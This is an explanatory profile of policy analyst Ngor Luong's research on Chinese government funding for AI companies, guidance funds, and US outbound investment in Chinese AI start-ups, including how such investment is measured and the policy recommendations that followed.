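# Ngor Luong on Chinese AI investment and US outbound restrictions

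## Who Ngor Luong is and how China's government supports AI companies

Ngor Luong is a policy analyst who studies how China funds artificial intelligence (AI). From 2021, Luong and her colleagues at Georgetown University traced public funding for Chinese AI companies, and then American investment in them. Both subjects had become political in Washington, where officials worried that American investors were helping companies whose products the Chinese military might buy. Since January 2025, the US Treasury has banned some investments in Chinese technology companies and required notice of others.

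### Career and wider work

Before joining Georgetown, Luong worked on 5G mobile networks and China's industrial policy (the money and rules a government uses to build up chosen industries) at the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 biography, *Ngor Luong*. She then became an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and held a nonresident fellowship at the Atlantic Council, another think tank. CSET's *Ngor Luong* page now lists her as an alumna, and the Atlantic Council's *Ngor Luong* page lists her as a former fellow. Her time at CSET included a fellowship at the State Department, and she served as a policy adviser in the department's Office of the Chief Economist. She later joined the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study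 what trade with China means for national security, as a senior policy analyst. She still held that post in March 2026, though the commission's *Commission Staff* page does not list her.

CSET is a research centre at Georgetown that works on technology and national security policy. Helen Toner, who helped found it in 2019, became its interim executive director in September 2025, as CSET (2025) announced. Besides reports, CSET publishes English translations of foreign documents on AI. Luong relies on these translations, often citing Chinese plans, budgets and ministry notices in her footnotes.

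Luong has also written well outside finance. She studied where in China the AI jobs are with Dahlia Peterson and Jacob Feldgoise, and she is a co-author of the book *Chinese Power and Artificial Intelligence*. The work furthest from her usual subject is a report on American policy, *AI Governance at the Frontier*, which she wrote with Mina Narayanan, Jessica Ji and Vikram Venkatram. In it, Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) identify the assumptions behind five proposals for governing the most capable AI systems, which came from OpenAI, a group of civil society organisations, a team of academic authors, California's legislature and members of Congress. They ask of each proposal why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how, and then check the answers against each other. For instance, a proposal that gives a job to outside auditors assumes that such auditors exist and can get access to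 the models. Four of the five proposals depend on outside auditors, and four depend on a government with enough technical staff to set standards. The proposals have much less in common on which techniques reduce risk. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues decline to say which proposal is best, but they advise policymakers to work on the conditions that several proposals need, since that helps whichever one is adopted.

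### How venture investing works

Much of Luong's research concerns venture capital, which is money invested in young companies in exchange for shares. A start-up raises it in rounds. A small seed round may pay for a prototype, and later rounds (Series A, Series B and so on) pay for staff and expansion, usually at a higher price per share if the company has done well. Investors may get their money back when the company sells shares on a stock exchange or another company buys it.

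Several investors normally join a funding round. Luong and Margarita Konaev point out in *In & Out of China* (2023), a summary for CSET, that Crunchbase, the commercial database they used, doesn't show how much each investor contributed. If one Chinese fund and two American funds together put $60 million into a company, the database lists the three funds and the total, so nobody can tell from it how much of the money was American.

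A venture investor is usually a fund. Its general partner chooses which companies to invest in and runs the fund from day to day. Most of the money comes from limited partners, such as pension funds, universities or, in China, state-owned companies and banks. A good investor also brings intangible benefits, such as advice, contacts, help with hiring, and a reputation that attracts other investors.

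### The 2017 plan and "going out"

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which called on companies as well as ministries to help make China the global centre for AI by 2030. Luong (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, described a policy with a domestic side and a foreign one. At home, China was to build up its own technology so that it depended less on foreign suppliers. One Chinese scholar whom Luong cites expected the country's aviation industry to be "paralyzed" if foreign companies withheld their design software.

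The plan urged companies to "go out", the official phrase for investing and expanding overseas. Between 2019 and 2023, the internet companies Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent and the facial recognition company SenseTime all bought stakes in foreign companies, most often in the United States and less often in Britain and Singapore. But the motives Luong lists for such deals are ones any large company might have: to learn about a technology, find a partner or lock out a competitor. A foreign stake alone is therefore weak evidence of state direction, even when the state has asked for the investment.

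### The state's tools

Research grants are the oldest form of support, and the government pays for most of the basic research in AI. China's research and development spending across all fields passed 3 trillion RMB ($421 billion) in 2022, up 10 percent from the year before. The two largest funders of basic research, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the National Natural Science Foundation, had 170 billion and 42.8 billion RMB for 2023. These figures are not limited to AI, and Luong gives no total for AI alone. The AI programmes she names include a national "megaproject" that began in 2018 and involved universities, companies and laboratories, and six projects on generative AI that the foundation announced in December 2023.

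Some of the research money goes directly to companies. China's State Key Laboratories, which do basic research for both civilian and military purposes, received $925 million in 2019. By July 2022, companies such as iFlytek, Huawei and ZTE ran nearly 40 percent of the 469 known laboratories. The government wants research closer to products because it thinks China is bad at commercializing research, a problem Xi Jinping raised in 2021.

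The government also supports companies more directly, through subsidies. In 2018 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology launched the "Little Giant" programme for small and medium-sized companies in strategic industries such as manufacturing, hardware and software. By July 2023 it had named 12,756 Little Giants, though Luong notes that it is hard to tell whether all of them have received money. The central government set aside 10 billion RMB ($1.4 billion) in grants and subsidies between 2021 and 2025 for the first three of five batches. Venture investors had put 1,597 billion RMB ($224 billion) into Little Giants since 2018. The subsidies are about 0.6% of that, which suggests that the title may be worth more to a company than the grant, but the ministry may also pick companies that investors already like. These totals aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations,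 and they include many companies that have nothing to do with AI.

Stock exchanges give companies a way to raise larger sums. Shanghai's STAR Market is meant to help technology companies go public quickly, including those in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology, and it has looser rules on IPO pricing. Beijing wants its technology companies to list at home, but many still listed abroad. In January 2023, the three largest American exchanges listed 252 Chinese companies.

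Government guidance funds support companies that have not yet listed on a stock exchange. Public bodies set up these funds to earn returns and advance industrial policy. The state can become a shareholder through these funds or through companies it owns. Luong's clearest example is Hikvision, an AI and facial recognition company in which a subsidiary of the state-owned China Electronics Technology held 36 percent.

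The state is also a customer. In 2020 the People's Liberation Army gave 4Paradigm, a commercial AI company, a contract for software to support decisions and help people and machines work together. Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy reported the contract in a CSET study of Chinese military purchasing, and Luong later cited it in her testimony to show that most AI software is adaptable, so a military buyer can often adjust a commercial product. 4Paradigm also sells to civilian customers, and a rule that covers only purely military AI will miss companies like it. One contract is enough to show this, but not how common such sales are or how much they matter to the companies.

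The last tool is official signals, which Luong ranks below the others. China's banking and insurance regulator planned a "traffic light" system to tell private investors which sectors the government considered productive. Luong thinks many Chinese investors do best to follow such signals, particularly while the government campaigns against what it calls the "disorderly expansion of capital". This is plausible, but she offers no data on investors who changed their plans because of a signal.

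Luong describes subsidies as prone to corruption, waste and poor coordination, and government rules add further costs. A draft standard from October 2023 would have barred companies from training on data with more than 5 percent "illegal and unhealthy information". Participants at a forum on AI law worried that developers would need risk assessment teams alongside their engineers. AI workers were also in short supply, meeting only a tenth of demand by one estimate.

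The support has grown since that testimony. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the commission, Luong (2026) describes the "AI+ Initiative" of August 2025, in which the State Council made widespread use of AI the central aim of its policy. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by as much as half, and the government subsidises customers' use of already cheap AI models. Cheap power has not guaranteed demand, since data centres in those regions ran at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity. The state also backs open models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to use. Luong argues that Chinese factories can adapt small open models and improve them with data collected through use, without the advanced chips that US export controls keep from China. Boullenois, Black and Caruso (2026) also find in *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy*,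 a study of Chinese industry as a whole, that state intervention is becoming broader despite pressure at home and abroad.

### The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance

In October 2017, three months after the State Council issued its plan, four central government bodies led the creation of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a membership organisation for companies, universities and public agencies. By 2019, China had 190 similar AI alliances, up from 83 in 2017. Some control access to funding. Hangzhou, for example, requires membership of its local technology alliance for certain research subsidies.

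For *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (2021), Luong and Arnold looked up all 567 names on the national alliance's March 2020 membership list, using company websites, press coverage and commercial databases. They found 511 companies, 31 academic institutions and 21 government bodies. Roughly 71 percent of members came from Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Guangzhou. The alliance ran 40 conferences in 2019, organised training, and had ten working groups that wrote papers on topics such as technical standards and patents.

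Companies officially run the alliance. Luong and Arnold doubted that they do in practice, because the state's share of members rises with rank. State-owned companies and government bodies made up 9 percent of ordinary members, 19 percent of board members and nearly half of the 28 vice-chairs. Luong and Arnold thought it "reasonable to assume" that the alliance follows the central government's priorities where these differ from the industry's. The vice-chairs' affiliations are circumstantial evidence for that. The alliance's conduct is also consistent with it, since the alliance wanted bodies like itself to lead the standardisation of AI chips, ahead of private companies.

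The members' own businesses tell a more mixed story. Of the 158 companies that did nothing but AI, the largest group, 29 percent, sold business services such as consulting and marketing tools, which the government's three-year action plan for AI did not list among its priorities. Only 2 percent worked on general-purpose AI. So the state could dominate the top table while many members went on selling whatever customers would buy. (The list predates the boom in large language models, and the mix is probably different now.)

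The alliance also holds national competitions, through which the state chooses companies to support. Finalists typically receive millions of RMB in venture funding, along with tax benefits, research subsidies and office space. iDeepWise, which works on deep learning and "brain-inspired" AI, won the medical AI competition in 2018. It received 500,000 RMB ($75,400) in cash, 6 million RMB ($905,000) in research subsidies over three years, and 20 million RMB ($3 million) in investment from a state-backed fund. Luong and Konaev's later summary for CSET describes the 20 million RMB as research subsidies, but the 2021 study itemises the award and lists that sum as investment. By the study's figures, about three quarters of the award was investment, which, unlike a subsidy, is made in exchange for shares.

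Luong and Arnold called such sums small but potentially decisive for a young company. In 2019 iDeepWise became the first AI company to receive money from Hubble, the venture arm of the telecoms company Huawei. The prize may have helped by raising iDeepWise's profile, as Luong and Konaev suggest such awards can. But this is only one example, and a company good enough to win a national competition might have found investors anyway.

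## 2021: How government guidance funds work and where they fail

In March 2021, Luong, Arnold and Murphy published *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, a study based on hundreds of Chinese-language documents, mostly from November 2014 to November 2020, including official policies, audits, press reports, interviews and blogs. They graded the sources by how closely each reflects the position of the Chinese authorities. The People's Daily and the National Audit Office count as authoritative, state-sponsored media and academic institutions as quasi-authoritative, and private consultancies and non-state media as non-authoritative. The grades don't measure accuracy. An official newspaper can report Beijing's view faithfully and still get its facts wrong, and many of the study's statistics come from Zero2IPO, a private market research firm with no official standing.

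### How a fund raises and invests its money

A central, provincial or local government agency sponsors each fund. The sponsor sets a fundraising target, pays in part of it from its own budget (commonly 20 to 30 percent) and seeks the rest, called social capital, from other investors. To attract them, it may give up its own interest payments or agree to bear their losses.

A general partner then runs the fund. This can be a body the agency created, a state-owned investment company or an outside professional. Some invest directly in companies or in projects such as factories. Others put the money into smaller "sub-funds", whose managers choose the companies. *Lan Xiaohuan on government industry guidance funds in China*, an excerpt from an economist's book, gives the usual pay for a private equity manager as 2 percent of the investors' money each year, whatever the result, plus about 20 percent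 of any profit above an agreed return, typically 8 percent a year.

"Social capital" can include money from state-owned companies and banks, although the term sounds private and many Chinese commentators use it that way. Suppose a city announces a fund with a target of 10 billion RMB and contributes 20 percent, or 2 billion. The other 8 billion counts as social capital, so the city can claim that each RMB from its budget attracted four more. But if state-owned companies and banks supply 6 billion of that 8 billion, the city has attracted only one private RMB for each of its own, and 80 percent of the fund is state money. If the fund raises only 43 percent of its target, in the same proportions, the private money comes to 860 million RMB. At Lan's rate, the manager of the full 10 billion would collect 200 million RMB a year even if the fund lost money.

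The 80 percent in this example is realistic. In 2018 Shandong's auditors found that the government and provincial state-owned companies had supplied 80.52 percent of the money in four provincial funds. State-owned investors may be less demanding than private ones. A former senior official explained that these investors can say they were following government policy if they lose money in a guidance fund, but they take the blame if they lose it in an ordinary fund.

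Guidance funds date from the early 2000s, but most are much younger. Lan traces the boom to a budget reform in 2014, after which the State Council strictly limited the subsidies local governments could pay to companies from their budgets. Higher levels of government could also take back money that a local government hadn't spent within two years, so local officials needed a new way to spend it. By early 2020 there were 1,741 funds. They had a combined target of 11 trillion RMB ($1.55 trillion) and had raised 4.76 trillion, or 43 percent. Some of the shortfall was because many of the funds were only a few years old and still raising money.

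### What officials hoped for

The main attraction of guidance funds was market discipline. Officials who hand out subsidies don't risk their own money and, as one adviser to the national funds admitted, are "not good at making business judgments". Professional managers and profit-seeking investors should choose better, and they also bring contacts and information.

Officials also wanted patient capital, which can wait years for a return. Many technology companies run short of cash between a working prototype and large-scale sales, and private investors often prefer quicker profits. The Beijing Science and Technology Innovation Fund has a life of 15 years, while Lan gives 7 to 10 years as typical for private equity. Weifang, a city in Shandong, set up a fund to help a local company build a production line for car transmissions. The city's finance director called it a success, but the money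 was mostly a loan, with 100 million RMB in debt and only 13.2 million in shares.

The remaining benefit was coordination. A guidance fund can help its companies get office space, subsidies and staff, as one fund in Beijing's Daxing district does.

### Where the funds fell short

The National Audit Office examined 235 funds in 16 provinces in 2016. CSET translates its finding as "only 15% of funds in place actually raised social capital", which suggests that about 200 of the funds raised none. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, a 2023 article in the China Quarterly, Wei, Ang and Jia take the same audit to mean that private capital made up 15 percent of the money raised. Their reading seems likelier, because "funds in place" makes more sense as money than as organisations. But if the auditors were counting social capital, some of that 15 percent probably came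 from state-owned companies, which would make the private share lower.

Funds often left money idle after receiving it. The auditors later checked 36 venture capital guidance funds in 11 provinces and found that six had never made an investment. Some places had too few suitable companies. Zero2IPO described local governments that opened AI funds in regions with hardly any AI companies, and managers who then invested in businesses that barely met the rules. City and district governments had set up nearly 1,300 funds by mid-2019, and one city in central China had almost ten for the same group of emerging industries.

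The funds also avoided young companies. According to a state financial news outlet, 6.41 percent of their investments were at the seed stage and 18.69 percent at the start-up stage, while the rest went almost entirely to companies that were already expanding or mature. Local officials were cautious because they generally cared more about keeping state money safe than about high returns, and government finance or state-asset departments had the final say over investments in 29 percent of funds. Some managers avoided companies altogether. In Shandong, six sub-funds put 1.9 billion RMB into things like loans and asset management products.

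This evidence is biased toward problems, because auditors look for them and newspapers quote frustrated people. It shows that the problems were real and widespread, but not how a typical fund performed. The praise is no more neutral, since much of it comes from people who manage or sponsor guidance funds.

### The national chip fund

The best-known guidance fund is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", which the central government created in 2014 to build up China's chip industry. Its largest first-phase shareholders were the Ministry of Finance (25.95 percent), the investment arm of the China Development Bank (23.07 percent) and the state tobacco company (14.42 percent). A Beijing state investment company and China Mobile each held 7.21 percent. No private investor took part, according to a 2018 article that Luong and colleagues quote.

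This fund has had no trouble raising money. Its first phase brought in 138.7 billion RMB against a target of 120 billion. Leia Wang's analysis for the newsletter ChinaTalk, *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, puts the second phase, in 2019, at 204 billion and the third, in 2024, at 344 billion. The three phases total almost 690 billion RMB. In June 2026 the fund became the third-largest shareholder of SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, according to Cao's *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout* (2026).

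The fund's results are harder to judge. Wei and colleagues report a return of 125 percent between 2014 and 2019, but this figure comes from a brokerage and may cover only the 19 listed companies in which the fund had invested 31.3 billion RMB. The economist Barry Naughton found that the fund aimed for a return of just 5 percent and, to achieve it, had to split into a commercial part and a strategic part that sought no return. *Guiding Finance*, an article in the US policy journal American Affairs, reports his finding along with two opposing assessments of the fund's effect on the industry. Douglas Fuller, who studies Chinese technology companies, said that guidance funds "misallocate" money to inefficient state-owned firms. The OECD, the rich countries' economic research body, linked government funds' investments directly to the construction of new chip factories in China. Both could be right,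 because a fund can pay for a lot of capacity and still choose its companies badly.

State money dominates newer chip funds too. Li (2026) reported in *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy* that in July 2026 the state-owned insurer China Life planned to supply 4.999 billion RMB of a new 5 billion RMB chip fund. China's definition of social capital includes money from insurers, even state-owned ones.

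### Why the funds might still beat subsidies

Despite these faults, Luong and colleagues concluded that the funds were "very likely better" than state ownership or cash subsidies. With a subsidy, a government department decides who gets the money, which invites favouritism, and a company that fails has no investor to answer to. A fund has to persuade other investors to join and holds shares that may rise in value, which could be an improvement even if the resulting discipline is weak.

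They also saw signs that funds and local governments were learning. Some funds had earned high returns, attracted private investors or dropped bad partners. Local governments had commonly required funds to invest 70 percent of their money locally, but by 2017 many asked for 50 percent and a few for 40.

But if most of the limited partners are state-owned companies that can lose money without blame, much of the discipline disappears, and with it the main advantage over a subsidy. The report also has no figures comparing companies that received fund money with similar companies that received grants. Its short companion, *Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021), is a little more cautious and calls the funds "probably better", which fits the evidence.

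So that others could check how the funds developed, the longer report set out 19 indicators. Four concern fundraising: the size of funds, the share of investors without ties to the state, the number of foreign investors, and the gap between targets and money raised. Another five concern investment:

- how much money goes to early-stage companies
- how much of the money raised is actually in use
- whether more funds earn over 1.5 times what they put in
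- how easily funds can sell their shares
- whether professional managers or politicians make the decisions

The other ten deal with management. They cover whether governments close failing funds and stop opening unnecessary ones, what auditors find, and how much funds disclose. They also cover cooperation on large deals, looser local investment rules, the hiring of good managers, and a workable evaluation system. Few of the 19 include a number, so two people could score the same fund differently.

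### What happened after 2021

On fundraising, the totals have improved. CSET later published figures for 2022, and Leia Wang gives figures for the end of 2024.

| Date | Funds | Target (trillion RMB) | Raised (trillion RMB) | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 1,741 | 11.0 | 4.76 | 43% |
| 2022 | 2,107 | 12.84 | 6.51 | 51% |
| End of 2024, without infrastructure partnerships | 2,023 | 10.39 | 6.44 | 62% |

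The last row leaves out public-private infrastructure funds, which may account for some of the rise. It also counts money that investors have promised but may not have paid. *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金* (Yang 2025), a newspaper report on new fund rules, quotes a political adviser who put the money under management at only about 4.5 trillion RMB in June 2024.

Wei and colleagues found that, of the 1,849 individual funds in Zero2IPO's database in 2021, 26 percent had reached their target and another 61 percent were still raising money. Only 34 percent had made any investments, which suggests that about two thirds were idle, far more than the one in six the auditors found. The database covers every kind of fund, including new ones, and may miss some deals, so the true share of idle funds is probably lower.

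Their interviews with five people in Beijing suggest why. Leading venture firms can raise money elsewhere and dislike the conditions attached to guidance funds, so the applicants are the weaker firms. Funds can also lose support when local leaders change posts. In 2016 the capital of Guizhou, a poor southwestern province, helped set up a big data fund that was supposed to attract 100 to 150 billion RMB. The governor who had championed big data left for another post in July 2017, and by 2021 the database showed no investment by the fund. Guizhou also had few local businesses that needed big data services, so the fund might have struggled even if the governor had stayed.

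The central government has come to agree with much of the 2021 diagnosis. The *Guiding Opinions of the General Office of the State Council* (2025), issued that January, bar governments from setting up funds to lure companies from elsewhere. They tell provinces to prevent duplicate funds and forbid local governments to force state-owned companies to contribute. They also encourage lower local investment quotas and tell evaluators not to judge a manager on one project or one bad year. Managers' fees should generally be based on the money investors have paid in or the amount invested, which gives managers less to gain from setting a high fundraising target.

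Beijing tightened the rules again in June 2026. Counties and districts now need approval from higher levels of government to open new funds, and provinces must push similar funds to merge, which the 2025 document had only encouraged, according to Wang Jinghua's *从扩规模到提质量* (2026), a note for a Chinese rating agency. Between the 2025 document and the June rules, the national planning agency issued trial rules for evaluating where funds invest, Xinhua's *China issues government investment fund evaluation rules* (2026) reported. Issuing three sets of rules in 18 months shows that the government takes the problems seriously but had not solved them.

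Improving one indicator can worsen another. The Xiamen Municipal Government's *厦门市运用政府投资基金赋能产业链发展的若干措施* (2025) requires one of the city's funds to put at least 30 percent of its money directly into seed and start-up companies. To make that easier, the city raised the limit on the government's share to 70 percent. More money may reach young companies, but private investors will have a smaller role.

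The national trend is the same. Yang reports that by the first half of 2024, wholly or partly state-owned institutions accounted for over 80 percent of the capital committed to Chinese private equity and venture capital. Yue (2025), in *Balancing Safety, Returns, and Local Economic Benefits*, attributes the same share to government investment funds alone, a narrower group, so Yang or Yue is probably using terms loosely. Investors without state ties have not gained the larger role hoped for in the 2021 report. This doesn't prove that guidance funds drove them out. Leia Wang attributes much of the change to financial rules from 2018 that cut off the largest source of private Chinese money, and to the departure of foreign investors.

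### The new AI funds and fears of overinvestment

Two newer national funds put more emphasis on AI. In January 2025, days after Washington tightened its export controls on chips, the government created a 60 billion RMB fund for early-stage AI companies. A 100 billion RMB venture capital guidance fund followed in December. It works through three regional funds, and the managers of at least two of them belong to state-owned groups, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025). China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) reports that officials expect the venture fund to attract nearly 1 trillion RMB of regional and private capital. The central government would supply only about a tenth of the total, well below the usual 20 to 30 percent. Given the earlier record, the forecast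 looks optimistic unless local governments and state-owned companies provide most of the rest.

Leia Wang doubts that the money will still be a long-term investment by the time it reaches a company. A national fund may plan for 15 to 20 years, but the local officials who pass its money on change jobs every three to five years. Private managers want quick returns too, and more than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private equity deals include a clause that can force the company to buy back an investor's shares if it misses a goal, such as going public by a set date.

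Investors also tend to back whatever Beijing has just named as a priority. China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, many of them nearly identical, and more than 150 companies have begun making humanoid robots. Roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies have closed or deregistered in the past two years. Luong and colleagues had described the same duplication on a smaller scale in biotechnology.

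Leia Wang nevertheless thinks the waste may serve the state's purpose. Competition among the model developers cut the price of using their models by more than 90 percent, which helped AI spread through the economy and helped Chinese companies find customers abroad. Wang cites electric cars as a precedent. Some 500 ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019, and about 400 later closed, but the survivors could undercut foreign rivals. But Wang attributes that boom to subsidies, tax breaks and easy production licences. The boom is evidence that wasteful state support can build an industry, but not that guidance funds do so better than subsidies.

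## 2022 to 2024: Measuring investment between China and other countries

American venture firms were investing in some of the same Chinese AI companies as the state's guidance funds. By 2022 some people in Washington wanted the government to screen these deals, though nobody knew how much American money was involved. Weinstein and Luong (2023) tried to measure it in *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies*. Emily Weinstein was then a research fellow at CSET.

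### The Crunchbase figures

Weinstein and Luong used the Crunchbase database to identify Chinese AI companies and their funding rounds between 2015 and 2021 that included at least one American investor. They found 401 such rounds out of 2,299, with 167 American investors. In those rounds, 251 companies raised $40.2 billion of the $110 billion raised by all Chinese AI companies. Ninety-one percent of the American deals came at venture stages, when companies are young.

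Most rounds had only Chinese investors. Weinstein and Luong report that, among rounds without American investors, these made up 92 percent by number and at least 71 percent by value.

| Investors in the round | Rounds | Share of rounds | Money raised | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one American | 401 | 17% | $40.2 billion | 37% |
| Chinese only | 1,750 | 76% | $50 billion | 45% |
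| All other rounds | 150 | 7% | $20 billion | 18% |

Funding rounds with an American investor averaged $100 million, and the rest averaged about $37 million. Americans may have preferred big deals, but big rounds also tend to have more investors, so they are more likely to include an American.

The South China Morning Post reported that GGV Capital, a Californian firm that opened its first Chinese office in 2005, was the most active American investor, with 43 deals. Qualcomm Ventures and Intel Capital, the investment arms of two chip companies, made 13 and 11 deals. These counts are uncertain. CSET updated the report on 16 February 2023 after Qualcomm supplied new information, and the newspaper's figure of 13 may come from the earlier version. A person close to Intel said that Intel Capital had made only four AI deals in the period, according to *Intel backing of Chinese startups raises alarm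 in Washington* (2024), a Financial Times article reprinted in The Irish Times.

Counts can differ this much partly because people disagree about what an AI company is. In KrASIA's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors*, a reprint from Nikkei Asia, Luong compared AI to electricity, which every industry uses but which isn't itself an industry. In The Wire China's *Who Is Qualcomm Ventures?* (2023), Claire Chu, an analyst at the defence intelligence firm Janes, similarly asked whether a company that uses AI only behind the scenes is an AI company. A broader definition would raise both the American and Chinese totals, so the percentages are probably more reliable than the dollar amounts.

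### Why the $40.2 billion is not American money

Because Crunchbase doesn't split a round among its investors, the $40.2 billion includes the full value of every round that an American investor joined. If a company raises $100 million, with $10 million from an American firm and the rest from Chinese funds, the full $100 million is counted. If every round were split this way, the American contribution would be about $4 billion.

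The true figure could be well above that, because Americans sometimes supplied all the money. Fox News reported that Goldman Sachs was the only investor in one of the largest deals, which funded the robotics company 1KMXC. Weinstein and Luong say they don't know the American share, and investors often keep it private. Niessner (2019) reports in *Intel Capital backs two Chinese AI companies* that when Intel Capital backed two Chinese AI start-ups in 2019, it announced $117 million for 14 companies worldwide and declined to break the sum down.

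Some accounts dropped the caveat. The article in KrASIA reported that American investors put over $40 billion into the 251 companies. CNAS's *A Call for Overdue Action to Rein In Outbound Investment* (2023), a commentary from a Washington think tank, likewise said that American investors funded Chinese AI companies "with $40.29 billion". It covers a longer period than CSET's paper and counts many more deals and companies, so it probably draws on a different search, but its total would have the same flaw if it added up whole rounds. Fox Business' *US weighs restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms* kept the caveat but misread two other figures. It reported that 92 percent of all rounds had no American investor, which is impossible if Americans joined 17 percent of them, and it misread the 71 percent figure in the same way.

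*The CCP's Investors* (2024), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP (the Chinese Communist Party), later showed how much some investors had actually contributed. The committee collected information from five venture firms: GGV, GSR Ventures, Qualcomm Ventures, Sequoia Capital and Walden International. They had invested at least $3 billion in companies that the committee linked to China's military, surveillance, human rights abuses or chip ambitions. About $1.9 billion went to AI companies. Qualcomm Ventures, for example, invested $9.5 million in the facial recognition company SenseTime in 2017 and another $9.5 million in 2018.

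Sequoia's $1.4 billion stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes up almost three quarters of the AI total. The five firms' other investments in the AI companies the committee singled out come to about $500 million. The committee believes its totals are far too low, because it examined only five firms and one of them, GSR, would not give exact amounts. But some of the money may not have been American. The committee included investments from renminbi funds, and Sequoia told the committee that its Chinese arm's renminbi funds had no American limited partners.

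A venture firm's nationality is therefore a poor guide to where its money comes from, and this became a bigger problem in 2023, when Sequoia and GGV split off their Chinese businesses. Sequoia's Chinese business became HongShan, and American investors were still its largest source of capital that year. A database that lists HongShan as Chinese will miss this American money, which an older database might have overcounted.

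### Whether the advice matters more than the money

Weinstein and Luong were more concerned about intangible benefits than about cash. Weinstein told Nikkei Asia that Chinese AI companies "are going to find the money regardless", but that being able to say Intel had backed them was an added benefit, especially when they might not yet have a product to show.

Their example is Eeasy Tech, a company in Zhuhai that designs AI chips for facial recognition. Intel Capital invested in 2019 and took a board seat. In her 2024 testimony, Luong said this raised Eeasy's profile and led to more investment from a state-backed venture firm in Zhuhai. Intel's investment may have had that effect, but local governments often want their funds to invest locally, and a chip designer in Zhuhai would have been an obvious choice even without Intel.

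ZongMu, which makes self-driving technology, is a stronger case. The phone maker Xiaomi's investment fund led its $190 million funding round in 2021, and Qualcomm Ventures joined. Qualcomm also gave ZongMu access to Snapdragon processors, which are harder to replace than a good reputation. Weinstein and Luong argued that this access filled a "critical gap" that ZongMu could not have filled as easily without American help. But Qualcomm could have supplied the chips without buying shares, in which case a limit on investment would have made no difference and export controls would have been the relevant tool.

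The House committee found more examples of this kind of help. Lip-Bu Tan, Walden's founder, sat on the board of the chip equipment maker AMEC, whose chief executive had never run a company before. By his own account, Tan advised AMEC on strategy and introduced it to shareholders and customers. GGV ran financial training with Tsinghua University for its portfolio companies, and one of its partners described himself as "a part time therapist" to founders. Venture firms benefit from appearing useful, so their marketing is weak evidence. But some of these statements were made to a hostile committee, when the firms had more reason to play down their help.

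If American investors' help mattered a great deal, Chinese start-ups should have suffered when those investors left, as most now have. China Innovation Watch, using figures from the data company Dealroom, puts American investors' share of Chinese start-up funding at over 20 percent in 2017 and 2018 and under 2 percent in early 2025. They began leaving well before Washington restricted investment. PitchBook's *Examining US Investments in China* (2023) counts 107 commitments by American limited partners in 2018 and 31 in 2022.

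*Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026), a PitchBook note, finds that for AI alone, deals with foreign investors fell from a peak of 9 to 10 percent of total value between 2018 and 2021 to 3.7 percent more recently. The peak is hard to reconcile with CSET's figures, in which rounds with *American* investors alone made up 37 percent of the money. The two databases differ much less on the size of the market, which PitchBook's yearly totals put at $85 billion for 2016 to 2021. PitchBook may treat the Chinese arms of firms like Sequoia as Chinese, or it may count only part of the value of a round with both Chinese and foreign investors. Until someone explains the discrepancy, estimates of how much Chinese AI depended on American investors can differ by a factor of four.

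Total venture investment in Chinese AI fell from $23.3 billion in 2021 to $7.8 billion in 2023, then rose to $10.5 billion in 2025. Early-stage deals fell from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2025. Many companies evidently did not find funding. But venture investment in China fell across all sectors, and AI's share of it rose from 11.7 percent in 2023 to 19.6 percent in 2025, so the loss of American investors can explain only part of the drop.

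The state has filled some of the gap. Government-linked investors took part in more than 140 AI deals in 2025, compared with fewer than 10 a year before 2018. Lazarus (2026) reported in May that DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese model developer, had taken its first outside investment, from the Chinese government. Weinstein's remark looks right for companies like DeepSeek but is less convincing for unknown start-ups, which by her own argument gained the most from an American investor's name.

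### The four recommendations

Weinstein and Luong thought there was enough American investment to justify a closer look, but that the government did not yet know enough to regulate it well. They recommended that Washington:

- decide what a review of outbound investment is meant to achieve
- run a pilot programme to collect data, with new disclosure rules for American funds and for companies that invest in China
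- extend the Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies, whose publicly traded securities Americans may not buy, to private companies and to more sectors
- stop American investment in companies on the Entity List, perhaps by making investors sell existing stakes

The first two proposals would produce information and the last two would restrict investment, which doesn't quite fit the advice to understand the problem first. Still, adding companies to existing lists is modest compared with what the House committee called for a year later, which was a ban on investment in companies on any of about nine government lists and restrictions on whole sectors.

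Luong also wanted Washington to talk to its allies, because investors from other countries might replace the Americans. The table above gives some support for this worry. Rounds with no American investor, excluding those funded only by Chinese investors, raised about $20 billion, and much of that probably involved investors from third countries.

### Chinese money abroad

Luong and her colleagues also used Crunchbase to track Chinese investment in foreign AI companies. They published studies of Southeast Asia and of the Quad, a diplomatic group of the United States, Australia, India and Japan. According to Luong and Konaev's summary for CSET, the United States had by far the strongest AI investment ties with China of the Quad countries from 2010 to 2021. Australia, India and Japan each had more AI investment activity with China than with one another, even though the Quad is meant to cooperate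 on technology.

In Southeast Asia, Chinese investors were less active than American investors, though Chinese investment had grown over the decade. China's large technology companies were building other commercial links there, mainly in Singapore but also in Indonesia and Malaysia. Despite talk of a technology partnership with Russia, Chinese investors had put little into Russian AI.

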